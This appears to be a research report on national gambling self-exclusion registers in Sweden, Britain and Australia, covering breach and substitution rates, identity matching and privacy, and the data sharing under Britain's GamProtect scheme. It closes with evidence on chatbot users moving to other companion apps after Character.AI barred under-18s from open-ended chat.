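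Most people with gambling problems do not sign up for self-exclusion. Nowatzki and Williams estimated from the number of agreements that between 0.4% and 1.5% of Canadian problem gamblers used it. Bijker and colleagues combined surveys conducted since 2010, mostly in Australia and New Zealand, and estimated the share at 15.2%. The two estimates do not measure quite the same thing, because some of those surveys counted anyone who had ever excluded themselves.

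According to *Mandatory Third-Party Exclusion of Individuals with Gambling Problems in Germany* (2025), limited coverage is one reason people can easily get round self-exclusion programmes. Where each venue keeps its own list, a gambler who wants to be excluded from all of them has to sign a separate agreement at each one, often inside the building they are trying to avoid. Nowatzki and Williams thought this might deter some people from signing any.

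## Gambling self-exclusion across all licensed operators

A national register replaces those separate agreements with a single registration. Sweden, Britain and Australia each have one. They are the closest precedent for competing AI providers acting together to protect a user, although gambling companies, unlike AI providers, risk losing their licences if they ignore the rules.

### What the registers cover and leave out

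| | Spelpaus (Sweden) | GAMSTOP (Britain) | BetStop (Australia) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2019 | April 2018 | August 2023 |
| Covers | Licensed gambling online and in most physical venues | Licensed gambling websites and apps | Licensed online and phone betting |
| Leaves out | Lottery tickets in shops, bingo halls, restaurant casino tables | All physical venues | Betting in person, gaming machines, casinos, lotteries |
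| Length | 1, 3 or 6 months, or open-ended with a 12-month minimum | 6 months, 1 year or 5 years | 3 months to a lifetime |
| People | About 110,000 enrolled (January 2025) | 614,738 excluded (July 2026) | Just over 49,000 registered since the start (September 2025) |

None of the three binds operators without a licence, many of which are based abroad.

Spelpaus ("gambling break") is the broadest of these registers and is run by the Swedish Gambling Authority, a government agency. Licensed sites check it whenever someone tries to log in, according to Håkansson and Komzia (2023) in *Self-exclusion and breaching of self-exclusion from gambling*. People rarely enter treatment because of the kinds of gambling it leaves out. Its 110,000 users are about 1% of Sweden's population, according to Tjernberg, Helgesson and colleagues (2025) in *Exploring the Users' Perspective of the Nationwide Self-Exclusion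 Service for Gambling Disorder*.

GAMSTOP began as a voluntary scheme for gambling websites, and the Gambling Commission, Britain's regulator, made participation a licence condition in 2020. Gamstop (2026), the non-profit that runs the scheme, reported that registrations in the first half of 2026 were 16% higher than a year earlier. More than half of the people on the register had chosen the five-year term, which they cannot cancel early.

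Someone on GAMSTOP can still walk into a betting shop, because Britain's physical venues have their own schemes. According to Ipsos MORI's *Process and Impact Evaluation of the Multi-Operator Self-Exclusion Schemes* (2020), the casino and bingo schemes cover all of Great Britain, those for arcades cover a radius of 1,000 metres, and the betting-shop scheme applies only to the shops that a person lists by address. Gamstop's annual review (2025) reports that the betting-shop scheme included about 6,000 shops at the end of 2024, but only 9,531 people had registered.

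BetStop is the narrowest of the national registers. The Australian Communications and Media Authority's *National Self-exclusion Register research* (2025) explains that BetStop covers about 180 betting companies, which must close the accounts of anyone who registers and stop sending them marketing.

The registration figures include people who do not have a gambling problem. In the Australian survey, 13% of BetStop users had not bet online or by phone in the year before they joined, and many of them wanted to stop the marketing. Tjernberg and colleagues interviewed one Swede who needed a 12-month exclusion to apply for debt relief, and another who had registered partly to stop a relative from gambling through her account.

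### Schemes that cover only some venues

An Australian industry body created a scheme that let gamblers exclude themselves from up to 35 venues at once, a middle ground between one venue and the whole country. They could sign up at a venue or with a counsellor elsewhere. In *Multi-Venue Self-Exclusion for Gambling Disorders*, Pickering, Blaszczynski and Gainsbury (2018) surveyed people who had been in the scheme for six months to two years. Nearly all had had problems with gaming machines.

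Of 48 people who answered the question, 18 (37.5%) had gambled at a venue on their own list, about six times each on average. Staff had caught two-thirds of the 18 at least once but missed more than half of the visits.

Gambling elsewhere was more common. About 63% had gambled at venues they had not listed, and 31% had used other forms of gambling. Some of the 63% had probably used those venues before, so the substitution rate is likely to be lower. Only 20% had given up all gambling except lotteries and similar games. Six of the 30 people who kept to their agreement said that gambling at other venues had helped them do so.

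Earlier studies of self-exclusion had found that 70% to 80% of people gambled at places their agreement did not cover. Pickering and colleagues suggest that the new scheme's wider scope may partly explain the lower figure. But only 44 of the 1,724 people enrolled in the scheme completed the survey, so chance alone could have moved the figure by about 13 percentage points in either direction. Even 35 exclusions left people many other places to gamble in a country with one gaming machine for every 121 people.

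The British betting-shop scheme has a similar weakness. Ipsos MORI interviewed users in 2019 and found that those who kept gambling mostly went to shops outside their exclusion. Few switched to another kind of gambling, although some started gambling online or increased their online gambling. Several of these people noticed this and joined GAMSTOP as well.

### Breaches of the Swedish register

Spelpaus leaves far fewer legal alternatives, yet many of its users still gamble while excluded. Håkansson and Widinghoff (2020), in *Gambling Despite Nationwide Self-Exclusion*, surveyed 997 Swedes who had gambled online at least ten times in the past year. Sixty-five had used Spelpaus, and 25 of them (38%) had gambled during the exclusion. Thirteen had played at online casinos, and nine had bought lottery tickets in shops, which Spelpaus does not cover.

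Håkansson and Komzia repeated the survey in May 2022 with 1,505 people who had gambled at least once in the past year. Of the 135 who had used Spelpaus, 65 had gambled while excluded, or 49% of those who answered the question. The earlier figure was 38%, but the second survey recruited a different mix of gamblers and a gap of this size could easily be chance, so the increase does not show that breaches became more common.

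In the 2022 results, 82% of the people in breach had played at online casinos, 47% had bet on sport and 43% had played lotteries. These percentages fit a total of 49 answers rather than 65, because the 40 people who had played at online casinos are 82% of 49 but 62% of 65. If the other 16 people did not answer, the share of all 65 who had played at online casinos could be anywhere from 62% to 86%.

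Neither survey asked whether the gambling sites had a Swedish licence. Later writers have sometimes overlooked this. For example, Tjernberg and colleagues give the 38% and 49% as the shares who had used unlicensed operators. They also cite a Swedish Gambling Authority survey that did ask about unlicensed operators, where the figure was 25%.

Medical records give a better idea of how people break their exclusions. *Multi-operator Self-exclusion as a Harm Reduction Measure in Problem Gambling* (Håkansson and Åkesson, 2022) examined the records of people who sought treatment at a clinic in southern Sweden during eight months of 2021. Of the 60 who had used Spelpaus, 41 (68%) had gambled while excluded, 28 of them on unlicensed websites.

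*Nationwide, Multioperator Self-Exclusion and Psychiatric Comorbidity in Patients with Gambling Disorder* (Miles, Rothschild and colleagues, 2023) covers a longer period at the same clinic, so some of the patients are the same. Of 114 self-excluders, 67 had gambled while excluded. Forty had used unregistered websites (substitution), and 14 had gambled under another person's identity (usually circumvention). Three had gambled in physical venues, and the records did not include a method for the other ten.

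These patients were all seeking help for a gambling problem. People who had stopped gambling after joining Spelpaus had less reason to visit the clinic, so the breach rates among its patients are probably well above the average for all Spelpaus users.

### Outcomes in Britain and Australia

The British figures look much better. In spring 2024, the research company Ipsos sent a survey to 175,000 Gamstop users, and 4,651 replied. According to Gamstop's annual review, three-quarters of respondents no longer gambled online, almost half no longer gambled at all, and 8% had used unlicensed or illegal operators.

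SBC News' *GAMSTOP scores 75% success rate amid changing UK landscape* (2025) treats the first of these figures as a measure of success. But as in most of the single-casino studies, there was no comparison group, so the figure includes people who would have stopped anyway.

The 8% may also be too low. If a quarter of respondents still gambled online but only 8% reported ever using an unlicensed operator, at least 17% were gambling online without reporting unlicensed use. Some of them may have returned to licensed sites after their exclusion ended or got past the checks, but others may not have known that the site they used was unlicensed, or may not have wanted to admit it.

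Respondents who used unlicensed operators were more likely to be suffering harm from gambling at the time. This could be because those operators are more dangerous or because people with worse problems are more likely to seek them out.

In May 2025, a research company emailed a survey invitation to 12,876 current and former BetStop users in Australia, and 381 (3%) completed the survey. Among respondents who had previously bet on sport or racing online or by phone, 81% had stopped and 15% had cut down. The remaining 4% bet as much as before or more.

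Although every licensed company must refuse people on the register, 19% had not stopped. In interviews, some people said they had used offshore sites or a relative's betting account. Companies may have let others gamble by mistake. Of the 56 survey respondents who still bet online or by phone, 83% said they were spending less.

The survey also measured gambling that BetStop does not cover. Among people who had bet in person before joining, 25% now did so more often, while 63% had cut down or stopped. Across all respondents, including those who had never bet in person, 16% had increased this kind of betting and 4% had taken it up. Among problem gamblers, 32% had increased it, compared with 2% of those at no risk.

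People can take up one type of gambling and still gamble less overall. The researchers interviewed several people who had started or increased gambling not covered by the register, and most said they gambled less in total and were better off. Their main problem had been betting online. Betting in person was harder to do on impulse because it meant travelling to a venue and withdrawing cash. In the earlier formula, the gambling they moved to has a relative risk below 1.

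The results for online casino games were more worrying. Most people who had played them before joining BetStop played less or stopped, but 13% played more. One man told interviewers that BetStop worked exactly as intended for betting, but that he had put money into offshore sites and did not think he would ever stop completely.

### Why the figures differ

The studies counted different things among different people:

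| Study | People who answered | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Håkansson and Widinghoff | 65 self-excluders who had gambled online at least ten times in the past year | Any gambling while excluded | 38% |
| Håkansson and Komzia | 133 self-excluders who had gambled in the past year | Any gambling while excluded | 49% |
| Håkansson and Åkesson | 60 self-excluders at a gambling clinic | Any gambling while excluded | 68% |
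| Pickering and colleagues | 48 volunteers from one scheme | Gambling at a venue on their own list | 37.5% |
| Ipsos survey for Gamstop | 4,651 volunteers, under 3% of those invited | Use of unlicensed operators | 8% |
| Australian Communications and Media Authority | Earlier online or phone bettors among 381 volunteers, 3% of those invited | Failure to stop betting on sport and racing online or by phone | 19% |

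In the two Swedish surveys, buying even a single lottery ticket from a grocery shop counted as a breach. If the nine people who bought such tickets in 2020 did not gamble in any other way while excluded, the breach rate without them would be 25%. Some of them probably did, so the rate for gambling that Spelpaus is meant to prevent is between 25% and 38%.

Both surveys also left out the register's clearest successes, because they recruited only people who had gambled in the past year. A person who joined Spelpaus in 2019 and never gambled again could not have appeared in the 2022 survey. If, for every self-excluder it included, that survey missed another who had kept to the exclusion, the breach rate among all of them would be about 24%, half the published figure.

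The lengths of the exclusions suggest the surveys did miss many such people. Only about a quarter of the self-excluders in the 2022 survey had chosen the longest option, but according to Miles and colleagues, two-thirds of the people on the register that September had an open-ended exclusion. Part of this gap is unavoidable because short exclusions soon expire while open-ended ones accumulate.

The British and Australian surveys probably err in the other direction. They invited registered people whether or not they had gambled recently, but fewer than one in 30 took part. Pickering and colleagues assume that people who stayed in their study had done better than those who dropped out, and the same may be true of people who answer a survey about a register. Someone who is gambling illegally may be especially reluctant to tell the organisation that runs the register.

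The share of excluded people who gamble with unlicensed operators could therefore be well above 8% in Britain, and the share who break their exclusion in Sweden could be well below 49%. The available studies don't support much more precise estimates.

### The share of offshore gamblers who are excluded

Gambling companies and campaigners often quote a different statistic, the share of unlicensed-site users who are on a self-exclusion register. It sounds similar but can be far higher.

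In Britain, the group Deal Me Out surveyed 100 people who had used the black market and had experienced gambling addiction. It found that 67% were using the black market to get round GAMSTOP. In a newsletter to operators, Gamstop (2025) compared this with its own figure of 8% and urged readers to rely on large samples. The main difference, however, is that Gamstop's figure covers GAMSTOP users rather than black-market users with a history of addiction.

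Both figures could be accurate. Suppose 600,000 people are on a register and 8% of them, or 48,000, use unlicensed sites. If those sites have 70,000 users in total, 69% of their users are on the register, even though 92% of the people on the register do not use them.

Similarly, AAP's *Self-excluded gamblers turn to illegal offshore sites* reports that half of the people in Australia who used an offshore site were on BetStop. The consultancy H2 Gambling Capital produced the figure for Responsible Wagering Australia, which represents licensed betting companies and wants stronger action against offshore competitors.

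This figure is hard to reconcile with the size of the register. Just over 49,000 people had ever joined BetStop by September 2025. Even if all of them had gone to offshore sites and made up half of the customers there, those sites could have had at most about 98,000 Australian customers. The same H2 report values the offshore market at A$3.9 billion a year, which would be about A$40,000 per customer. Perhaps the people the 50% is based on were much heavier gamblers than most offshore customers, or more likely to have joined BetStop.

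A regulator that wants to know whom illegal gambling sites harm should look at the share of those sites' users who have self-excluded. But to judge whether a self-exclusion register works, or whether a similar one might work for AI, it needs to know the share of self-excluded people who move to services the register doesn't cover.

### How unlicensed sites find excluded people

Some unlicensed sites seek out people on the register. The Gambling Commission's *Illegal online gambling* explored how British gamblers come to use such sites. The research began in March 2024 with a focus group of 11 people who had experienced gambling harm, followed by a survey of 1,007 online gamblers.

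Self-excluded people mostly found the sites by using search engines to look for gambling that GAMSTOP did not cover. They also described receiving emails, phone calls and targeted advertisements on social media. Some companies stated in the subject line of their emails that the site was outside GAMSTOP. A gambling company can do this without access to the register, because the scheme's name is enough to attract people looking for a way round it.

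One woman, whom the Commission calls Harriet, had two months of her exclusion left when she searched for a site that would accept her. Other sites then began to email her. On the sites she used, glitches threw her out mid-game, her winnings changed while she was playing, and she struggled to withdraw her money. She changed her phone number and email address several times, but the calls and messages continued.

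Harriet went looking for a site, but marketing can also reach people who are not trying to gamble. Another woman compared this marketing to someone reaching into her new life. Registers usually stop licensed companies from contacting excluded people directly, so much of the marketing that still reaches them may come from unlicensed companies, which offer them the least protection. The substitution rate may therefore depend both on how hard these companies pursue excluded people and on how strongly those people want to gamble.

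SBC News' *Gamstop finds nearly one-tenth of self-excluded gamblers use black market* (2025) reports that Gamstop has worked with the Gambling Commission to report illegal operators and remove their promotions. The Ipsos evaluation called for further restrictions on social media advertising, according to Credit Connect's *78% say of GAMSTOP users say it delivers results*. Neither source measures how much these steps reduce the number of self-excluded people who use illegal sites.

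### What wider coverage gains

The most obvious benefit of a shared exclusion scheme is convenience. In the Australian venue scheme, 64% of participants named being able to exclude themselves from several venues at once as a helpful feature, more than chose any other. A BetStop user told interviewers that before he joined, he would exclude himself from one company "and another would pop up". A national register also covers licensed companies that open after a person signs up.

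Convenience may explain why national registers seem to attract a larger share of the people who need them. In the Gambling Commission's survey, 38% of online gamblers with severe problems had ever joined GAMSTOP. In the 2022 Swedish survey, 75 of 198 problem gamblers (38%) had used Spelpaus. Both shares are more than twice the 15.2% that Bijker and colleagues estimated for self-exclusion of any kind. The populations differ too much for an exact comparison, but a register that signs up twice as many people could do more good overall even if they broke their exclusions just as often.

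Wider coverage also removes the easiest substitutes. To keep gambling, someone on Spelpaus has to find an unlicensed site, use someone else's identity or buy a lottery ticket. Håkansson and Widinghoff cite an earlier review of casino programmes in which between 12% and 75% of excluded people had gambled elsewhere. The British figure of 8% is below that range, and the Swedish Gambling Authority's 25% is near the bottom of it. But both figures count only gambling with unlicensed operators, and would be higher if they included legal gambling outside the registers.

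If fewer people move, those who do may face greater danger. Harriet's experience suggests that unlicensed sites can be worse than licensed ones, and AAP reports that about a third of Australians who used banned sites were betting on credit, which Australian law forbids. No study has measured the relative risk of unlicensed sites for excluded people, so the size of this effect is unknown. As the earlier arithmetic showed, joint action can fail if the remaining services are harmful enough. In the GAMSTOP case, where 8% of users said they had used unlicensed operators, those operators would have to be more than 12 times as harmful as licensed ones to cancel the benefit of exclusion. At Sweden's 25%, four times would be enough. Both calculations assume that everyone who used an unlicensed operator did so because of the exclusion and that everyone else stopped gambling.

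Researchers have not directly compared exclusion from one operator with exclusion from all operators among similar people. Breach rates cannot replace that comparison because schemes differ in what they count as a breach. Someone who excludes themselves from one casino and then gambles at another has kept a single-casino agreement but would have broken a national one. A wider register can therefore have a higher breach rate even if its users gamble less.

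The way governments introduce registers also makes comparison difficult. Sweden launched Spelpaus nationwide on the same day as its new licensing system, so there was no comparison group, and the licensing system changed the market at the same time. Once a national register exists, people who still exclude themselves from only one company are likely to have milder problems than those who exclude themselves from all of them. A randomised trial would avoid this difference but would have to deny full exclusion to some people who wanted it.

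The records are also incomplete. A company's data cover only its own site, and a register lists only who has signed up, so neither shows what an excluded person does on an offshore site. Håkansson and Åkesson suggest using gambling or loan records to follow people before and after they exclude themselves. Bank records could show spending across many operators, including some without a licence. Researchers could then compare people who excluded themselves from one company with people who had similar spending and joined a national register.

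## Matching people to a register, and what it costs in privacy

A national register protects people only if gambling companies recognise them. Carran (2025) explains in *Online Self-Exclusion* that each company has to detect excluded customers itself and turn them away. A company may fail to recognise someone who is on the register (a missed match), or mistake another person for someone on it and turn them away (a false match). Better identity data reduces both errors, but it also reduces everyone's privacy.

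### How each register recognises people

Sweden has the simplest check. Customers log in to licensed gambling sites with a national electronic identity tied to a unique personal number, so Spelpaus can match them even if they use a nickname or an old address. An excluded person can still get in under someone else's identity, as some of the Swedish clinic's patients had done.

BetStop compares personal details instead. People who register confirm an email address and a phone number, then give their name, date of birth and address, which the system checks against a government record such as a driving licence or passport. Betting companies send their customers' details to the firm that runs the register, which tells them which customers match. A check on one customer takes 2.5 milliseconds on average, according to the *Report of the Statutory Review of BetStop* (Eccles, 2025). By the end of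 2024, companies had made 21.9 billion checks, or about 44 million a day. Even a year later, only 34,266 people had an active exclusion, so nearly all of those checks must have been on people who were not on the register.

GAMSTOP asks for more personal information. According to its privacy policy, updated in July 2026, people who register give their name, date of birth, address and previous postcodes, along with any email addresses and mobile numbers they use or have used. They then prove their identity by answering questions from a credit reference agency or by letting software compare their face with an identity document. If neither works, staff look at their documents.

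Gambling companies must check all their customers against GAMSTOP every day, and again whenever someone logs in or tries to open an account. They send customers' details in hashed form, as strings of characters that are hard to convert back. After each check, GAMSTOP deletes the details of customers who aren't on the register.

### Missed matches

Richard Eccles, whom the Australian government appointed to review BetStop, found that people get past it in three main ways. Their details at the betting company differ from those on the register, they open an account in another person's name, or they share someone else's account.

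Details can differ by accident. Australian law requires a betting company to verify a customer's full name and either their address or date of birth, and many companies accept a preferred name. Someone who registers with BetStop as Elizabeth but bets as Liz may not be matched. People also move house and change phone numbers without updating their records. Others deliberately give a betting company different details, and Eccles cites a news report about a self-excluded person who lost more than A$70,000 after doing so.

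Approximate (fuzzy) matching catches some of these cases by treating similar entries, such as John and Jon, as possibly the same person. Both the register and the betting companies have adopted it. But it cannot detect someone who bets through a relative's account, because the details on that account are the relative's.

Nobody knows how many matches the register misses. The Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA), which regulates online betting, told the review that it was receiving 20 to 30 complaints a month about deliberate circumvention and that the number was falling. That is less than one complaint a month for every 1,000 active exclusions. ACMA, the betting industry and the firm that runs the register all believe that circumvention is rare, but Eccles considers its true extent unclear.

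Complaints are a poor measure, because someone who has found a way to keep betting has good reason not to complain. The Australian survey described earlier is also inconclusive, because some of those who kept betting were using offshore sites that never check the register. On the other hand, betting companies told Eccles about people who deliberately registered with incorrect details, kept any winnings and demanded their money back if they lost. These are anecdotes from an industry with an interest in telling them, but they suggest that some complaints may come from people who were never trying to stop.

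### Companies that fail to act

Some failures are the company's fault. The Daily Aus' *Online gambling sites found to have breached BetStop rules* reports that ACMA found repeated breaches by six betting companies during 2024. Some registered people were able to open accounts or place bets, and others received marketing. ACMA blamed gaps in the companies' systems. It fined the largest of them, Tabcorp, A$113,000 and ordered an outside review of its identity checks. Three others had to commission independent audits, and one received a formal warning. ACMA had yet to decide on a penalty for the sixth.

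ACMA had received 669 complaints about BetStop by the end of August 2025, some of them duplicates. About half came from excluded people who had been able to bet. Others concerned companies that had not closed an account, had let an excluded person open one or had sent marketing. Eccles expects compliance to improve as companies get used to the system. But the number of licensed companies has grown from about 130 to nearly 200 since BetStop began, and many of the smaller ones have less sophisticated systems.

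BetStop's charging method may also discourage checking. Companies share the cost of the register in proportion to how many checks they make, so a careful company pays more than a careless one of the same size. Several companies asked to pay by market share instead. Eccles kept the existing method for now, partly because nobody measures market share precisely enough. Eccles also pointed out that companies that check less often run a higher risk of penalties. A voluntary scheme with no penalties would lack that deterrent.

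Protection can also end abruptly. One company emailed gambling promotions to about 170 customers shortly after their exclusions ended, which the law allowed. Eccles recommends that companies stop marketing to former registrants unless they ask for it. He also wants companies to keep the betting history of people who return, so that staff can spot a relapse. Both ideas require a company to keep a record that a customer was once on the register, perhaps long after the customer wants it forgotten.

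### Why stricter checks are not always better

More than half of BetStop's users finish registering in under five minutes, and about 95% do it online without help. Eccles puts this speed above other considerations because many people register at a vulnerable time and want help at once. If registration took a day, some would change their minds before finishing. A stricter check that slowed registration could therefore reduce missed matches but leave more people unprotected.

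The alternative is to be stricter when people open a betting account. This doesn't slow down anyone asking for help, but it makes every customer hand over more information so that companies can find the few who are excluded. Eccles recommends that the regulator, the register and the industry work together on matching, and suggests they might eventually agree on one set of details for both registering and betting.

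Sweden largely avoids this choice because its residents already have an electronic identity that they use for other things. The choice would be much harder for a chatbot provider that has never asked its users for proof of identity.

### False matches and the size of the list

Even a very accurate check can produce mostly false matches if the list is short. Suppose companies have 100 million accounts between them, each belonging to a different person, and everyone on the list has one. The check recognises 90% of the people on the list and wrongly matches 0.1% of everyone else.

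| | Register of 1 million people | List of 10,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| Correct matches | 900,000 | 9,000 |
| Missed matches | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| False matches | 99,000 | About 100,000 |
| Share of matches that are correct | 90% | 8% |

The short list produces far fewer correct matches but about as many false ones, because nearly all the accounts belong to people who aren't on either list. For 90% of its matches to be correct, the check could wrongly match only about one in 100,000 people who aren't on the list, a hundredth of the rate in the example.

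Looser matching makes this worse. Suppose approximate matching raises the share of listed people recognised from 90% to 95%, but doubles the share of unlisted people wrongly matched from 0.1% to 0.2%. With the register of 1 million, companies correctly recognise 50,000 more people and wrongly match 99,000 more. With the list of 10,000, they correctly recognise only 500 more and wrongly match about 100,000 more.

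These error rates are invented. Matching on a name alone would confuse people constantly, but also requiring the same birth date and phone number would make such errors rare. A company can also ask for further proof before it locks an account, which would clear up many false matches but cause some inconvenience.

Correcting a false match can itself reduce privacy. When GAMSTOP learns that it has confused someone with a registered person, it may store the wrongly matched person's details to avoid repeating the mistake, even though that person never asked to be excluded. Better matching cannot solve a different problem at BetStop, where some people have registered others without their consent. Eccles reports that these cases can take significant time to investigate.

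### What a place on the register reveals

Being on a gambling register suggests that a person has struggled to control their gambling. Some people join only to stop the marketing, but a lender, employer or insurer who saw the list might still assume they had a gambling problem. An unscrupulous gambling company could use the list to find people who have trouble stopping.

Several betting companies asked for BetStop to notify all of them whenever someone registers, instead of making them send in customer data to be checked. Eccles rejected this because nobody could keep the information safe once nearly 200 companies of varying competence had it. Under the present system, a company learns only whether a particular customer is on the register.

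Australian law also protects the fact that someone is or was registered. Companies may not share it with one another, and passing it on for marketing is an offence. But several people told the review that marketing firms and offshore gambling companies had contacted them while they were excluded. These firms may have obtained contact details from old customer lists, so this doesn't prove that anyone leaked the register.

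For seven years after someone leaves GAMSTOP, Britain's gambling self-exclusion scheme, it tells gambling companies that the person was previously self-excluded. Each company decides for itself whether to accept them. After those seven years, GAMSTOP archives the data for another seven. Someone who joined for six months and left as soon as that period ended would remain in its records for more than 14 years.

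Whether membership of the register counts as health data affects how companies may use it. British law gives stronger protection to special category data, which includes information about health and can include information that only allows someone to infer an illness. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), explained in the *ICO's Regulatory Sandbox Phase 1 Outcome Report* (2021) that this depends on how certain the inference is and whether a company draws it deliberately and acts on it. A record that led a company to treat a customer as having a gambling disorder would qualify, while a record of how long someone played probably would not.

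GAMSTOP's policy lists face scans and health details in people's letters as special category data, but not the fact that someone has self-excluded. That may be defensible, because people join for various reasons and do not have to give one. It would be much harder to argue that a list of people whom companies had identified as suicidal or delusional is not health data.

### The British single customer view

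Britain has also tried to protect gamblers who never ask for exclusion. Online gamblers have about three accounts each on average, according to the law firm Wiggin, so each company may see only part of a person's losses. In 2020 the Gambling Commission challenged the industry to build a "single customer view" that would show when someone was at risk across several companies. Gambling companies had told a House of Lords inquiry that data protection law prevented them from sharing this information. The ICO replied that the law should not be a barrier, and in November 2020 it accepted the project into its regulatory sandbox, which advises organisations on new uses of personal data.

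The original idea was for companies to send a central system information about customers' behaviour, such as how much time and money they spent, whether they asked for refunds and whether they gambled more on payday. An algorithm would turn this into a risk score, which other companies would receive and act on.

In 2021 the ICO concluded that companies might lawfully share this information either because they were carrying out a task in the public interest or because they had a legitimate interest in preventing harm that outweighed the intrusion. Both grounds would let companies decide whether to share and allow customers to object. If the Gambling Commission made sharing a condition of every licence, companies could rely on a legal obligation instead.

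The Betting and Gaming Council, an industry body, then took over the project with six gambling companies and considered three versions. In the first, customers who excluded themselves from one company would be excluded from all six. In the second, companies would share the names of customers whose accounts they had closed because of a gambling problem. The third kept the risk score. They chose to start with the second, which needed much less data.

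The *ICO's Regulatory Sandbox Final Report* (2023) describes how this version, now called GamProtect, was to work:

1. A customer tells a company's staff that they have a gambling problem, are seeking treatment for one, will harm themselves or someone else, have a medical condition that means they shouldn't gamble, or want to stop forever because of their gambling.
2. The company confirms what the customer has said and closes the account.
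3. It shares the customer's first name, surname, date of birth, postcode, email address and mobile number with the other companies, but not the reason for the closure.
4. Any company that finds a match closes its own account for that person and tells them by email.

An earlier draft also covered customers who mentioned debt or said that gambling was affecting their work, studies or family, but the companies dropped those reasons in 2022.

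The companies argued that the six details were not health data, because customers could be on the list for various reasons. The ICO disagreed, because medical authorities recognise severe gambling problems as a mental health condition and the companies would be closing accounts on the assumption that a customer had one. It advised them to treat everything they shared as special category data.

The companies chose legitimate interests as their lawful basis, which the ICO agreed was likely to be appropriate. They needed a further justification because the information concerned health. The ICO suggested a provision for safeguarding people at risk, which can allow companies to use health data without consent when someone cannot protect themselves. GAMSTOP does not rely on consent for its exclusions either, because people can withdraw consent, and an exclusion they could end at will would be of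 little use.

The ICO was less satisfied with the safeguards. It asked the companies to explain how they would confirm a match, how customers could object, and why they needed to keep the data as long as they proposed. It found their draft privacy notice did not explain well enough why they might share a customer's data or what could happen as a result. It also recommended regular security tests and suggested that the companies consider cryptographic ways to compare lists.

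The ICO ended its involvement before any test with real customers, partly because the companies still had risks to deal with and partly to free its staff for other work. The companies later said they had dealt with the risks, but the ICO did not check this.

### GamProtect in practice

The pilot began in 2023 with the four largest gambling groups. In September 2024, Miller, the Gambling Commission's executive director, announced in *GamProtect Launch Event* (2024) that the scheme had identified 5,527 people. At least one company had found a match for 88% of them, and at least two had for 66%. Payment Expert's *Why Britain’s gambling operators share health data between rivals but not fraud* (2026) takes the 88% to mean matches with a competitor. If so, nearly nine in ten of these people would still have had an account elsewhere after a single company closed theirs.

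This is unusually direct evidence of vulnerable customers using more than one provider. It doesn't show whether they used their other accounts more after the closure, so we can't calculate a substitution rate from it.

The scheme has grown slowly. It had seven companies by May 2025, according to Lottery Daily's *Gamstop hits all targets since inception as charity prepares for new chapter* (2025). *GamProtect*, the Gambling Commission's reply to a freedom of information request, reports 12,778 people registered on 20 March 2026. GAMSTOP had 48 times as many in July 2026. GamProtect's list is close in size to the short list in the example above, which makes it especially important for companies to confirm a match before they close an account.

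People can now stay on the list for much longer than the companies first planned. In the version the ICO reviewed, a company would close a customer's account for two years. The companies later raised this to five. Payment Expert reports that companies now match people against the list for five years at first and up to 35 years in all, then keep their records in an archive for seven more. Someone who told a customer service agent about a gambling problem at 25 could still be matched at 60.

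Racing Post's *Privacy watchdog backs plans allowing financial data to be shared* reports early fears among gamblers that such a system would bring more account restrictions and closures. Arron, in *Will GamProtect benefit the industry and vulnerable players*, mentions concerns that companies might use the system for commercial purposes. Miller said that the scheme has protections against this and that companies share only a flag, with no other details about the customer. The government decided that a wider database was not justified, because it would intrude on people who gamble without ill effects.

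Customers may also stop confiding in staff once they know that one admission can close their accounts across the industry. Companies would then lose the warnings that the scheme depends on. Chatbot users often confide far more than gamblers do, so a similar scheme for chatbots might lose more this way.

Joining GamProtect was voluntary in 2024, but Miller warned that it could become compulsory, especially if too few companies took part. Wiggin's *Gambling White Paper Timeline*, whose latest entries date from early 2025, lists compulsory sharing as undecided.

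It is hard to tell how well GamProtect works. The Gambling Commission was contacted about it only seven times in the year to March 2026, but many customers may not know it exists. The Commission has no record of how many gambling attempts the scheme has blocked, and refuses to say whether it knows of people who gambled despite being on the list.

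## Whether AI users move when one provider restricts them

Some chatbot users move to another provider when theirs restricts them or changes its product, but no published study appears to show what share of vulnerable users do. The best evidence is users' own accounts, which show that people move and why, though those who talk about moving may not be typical. Developers who recruit displaced users provide weaker evidence, because they have a business to promote and do not see the users who gave up chatbots. Market-share figures are weaker still, because they do not track individuals.

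### Character.AI's age limit

Character.AI tried milder measures before it barred anyone. Dataconomy's *Character AI is closing the door on under 18 users* (2025) lists a monitoring tool for parents, filtered characters, limits on romantic conversations and reminders about time spent on the service. On 29 October 2025 the company announced that under-18s would lose open-ended chat by 25 November. It first capped their chats at two hours a day and planned to lower the cap over the following weeks, according to Nolan's *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots* (2025). Teenagers would still be able to make videos, stories and streams with the characters.

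The gradual reduction gave heavy users time to cut down, but also to find another app. Jain, a lawyer, objected that the company had not addressed the psychological effect of suddenly cutting off young people who had become dependent. Matt Navarra, a social media expert, told the BBC that the company's challenge was to offer something teenagers would still want to use, so that they did not move to less safe alternatives.

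Teenagers stood to lose different things from the ban. The Week's *How do teens really use AI companions* (2026) describes a study of 2,236 pre-ban posts by 13- to 17-year-olds in Character.AI's official community on Discord, a group-chat platform. Some of these teenagers talked to familiar characters for comfort, while others tried out different identities or wrote fiction, including one who wrote a three-book saga. A teenager writing fiction could continue with a general-purpose chatbot or a notebook, but one who relied on a single character for comfort would have more reason to look for another companion app. The substitution rate may therefore be highest among the users who most need protection.

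In June 2026, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported on where some of these users went. A Canadian developer who had launched a companion site in January 2026 said that people were leaving Character.AI and that he was "totally trying to capitalise on it". He said his core users were roughly 16 to 25 years old. A Paris developer, whose site had nearly 400 users, kept a list of more than 40 Reddit pages where he could promote it. A London developer said he gained his first 10,000 users by commenting on Reddit and paying a few TikTok influencers. He said users came from Character.AI communities "almost immediately", and his platform eventually had 100,000 users.

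Character.AI had grown to more than 20 million users, so even if all 100,000 had come from there, they would be only about 0.5% of its total. But the three sites were among dozens of small platforms, and other users went to larger services. The London developer collected no data on age, so we can't tell how many of his users were minors affected by the ban. Some may have been adults who chose to leave Character.AI.

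The Bureau also cites an estimate that people in Britain make between 46 million and 91 million visits a month to 110 companion sites. Without a comparable figure from before the ban, the estimate cannot show whether the ban increased traffic to Character.AI's competitors.

Some teenagers did not need to move to another provider. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) notes that it is easy to sign up to Character.AI with a false age and that, anecdotally, young people still get in. They are circumventing the restriction, as the Tumbler Ridge suspect did by opening a second account. A teenager who returns with a false adult age would appear in the company's records as one minor who left and one adult who joined.

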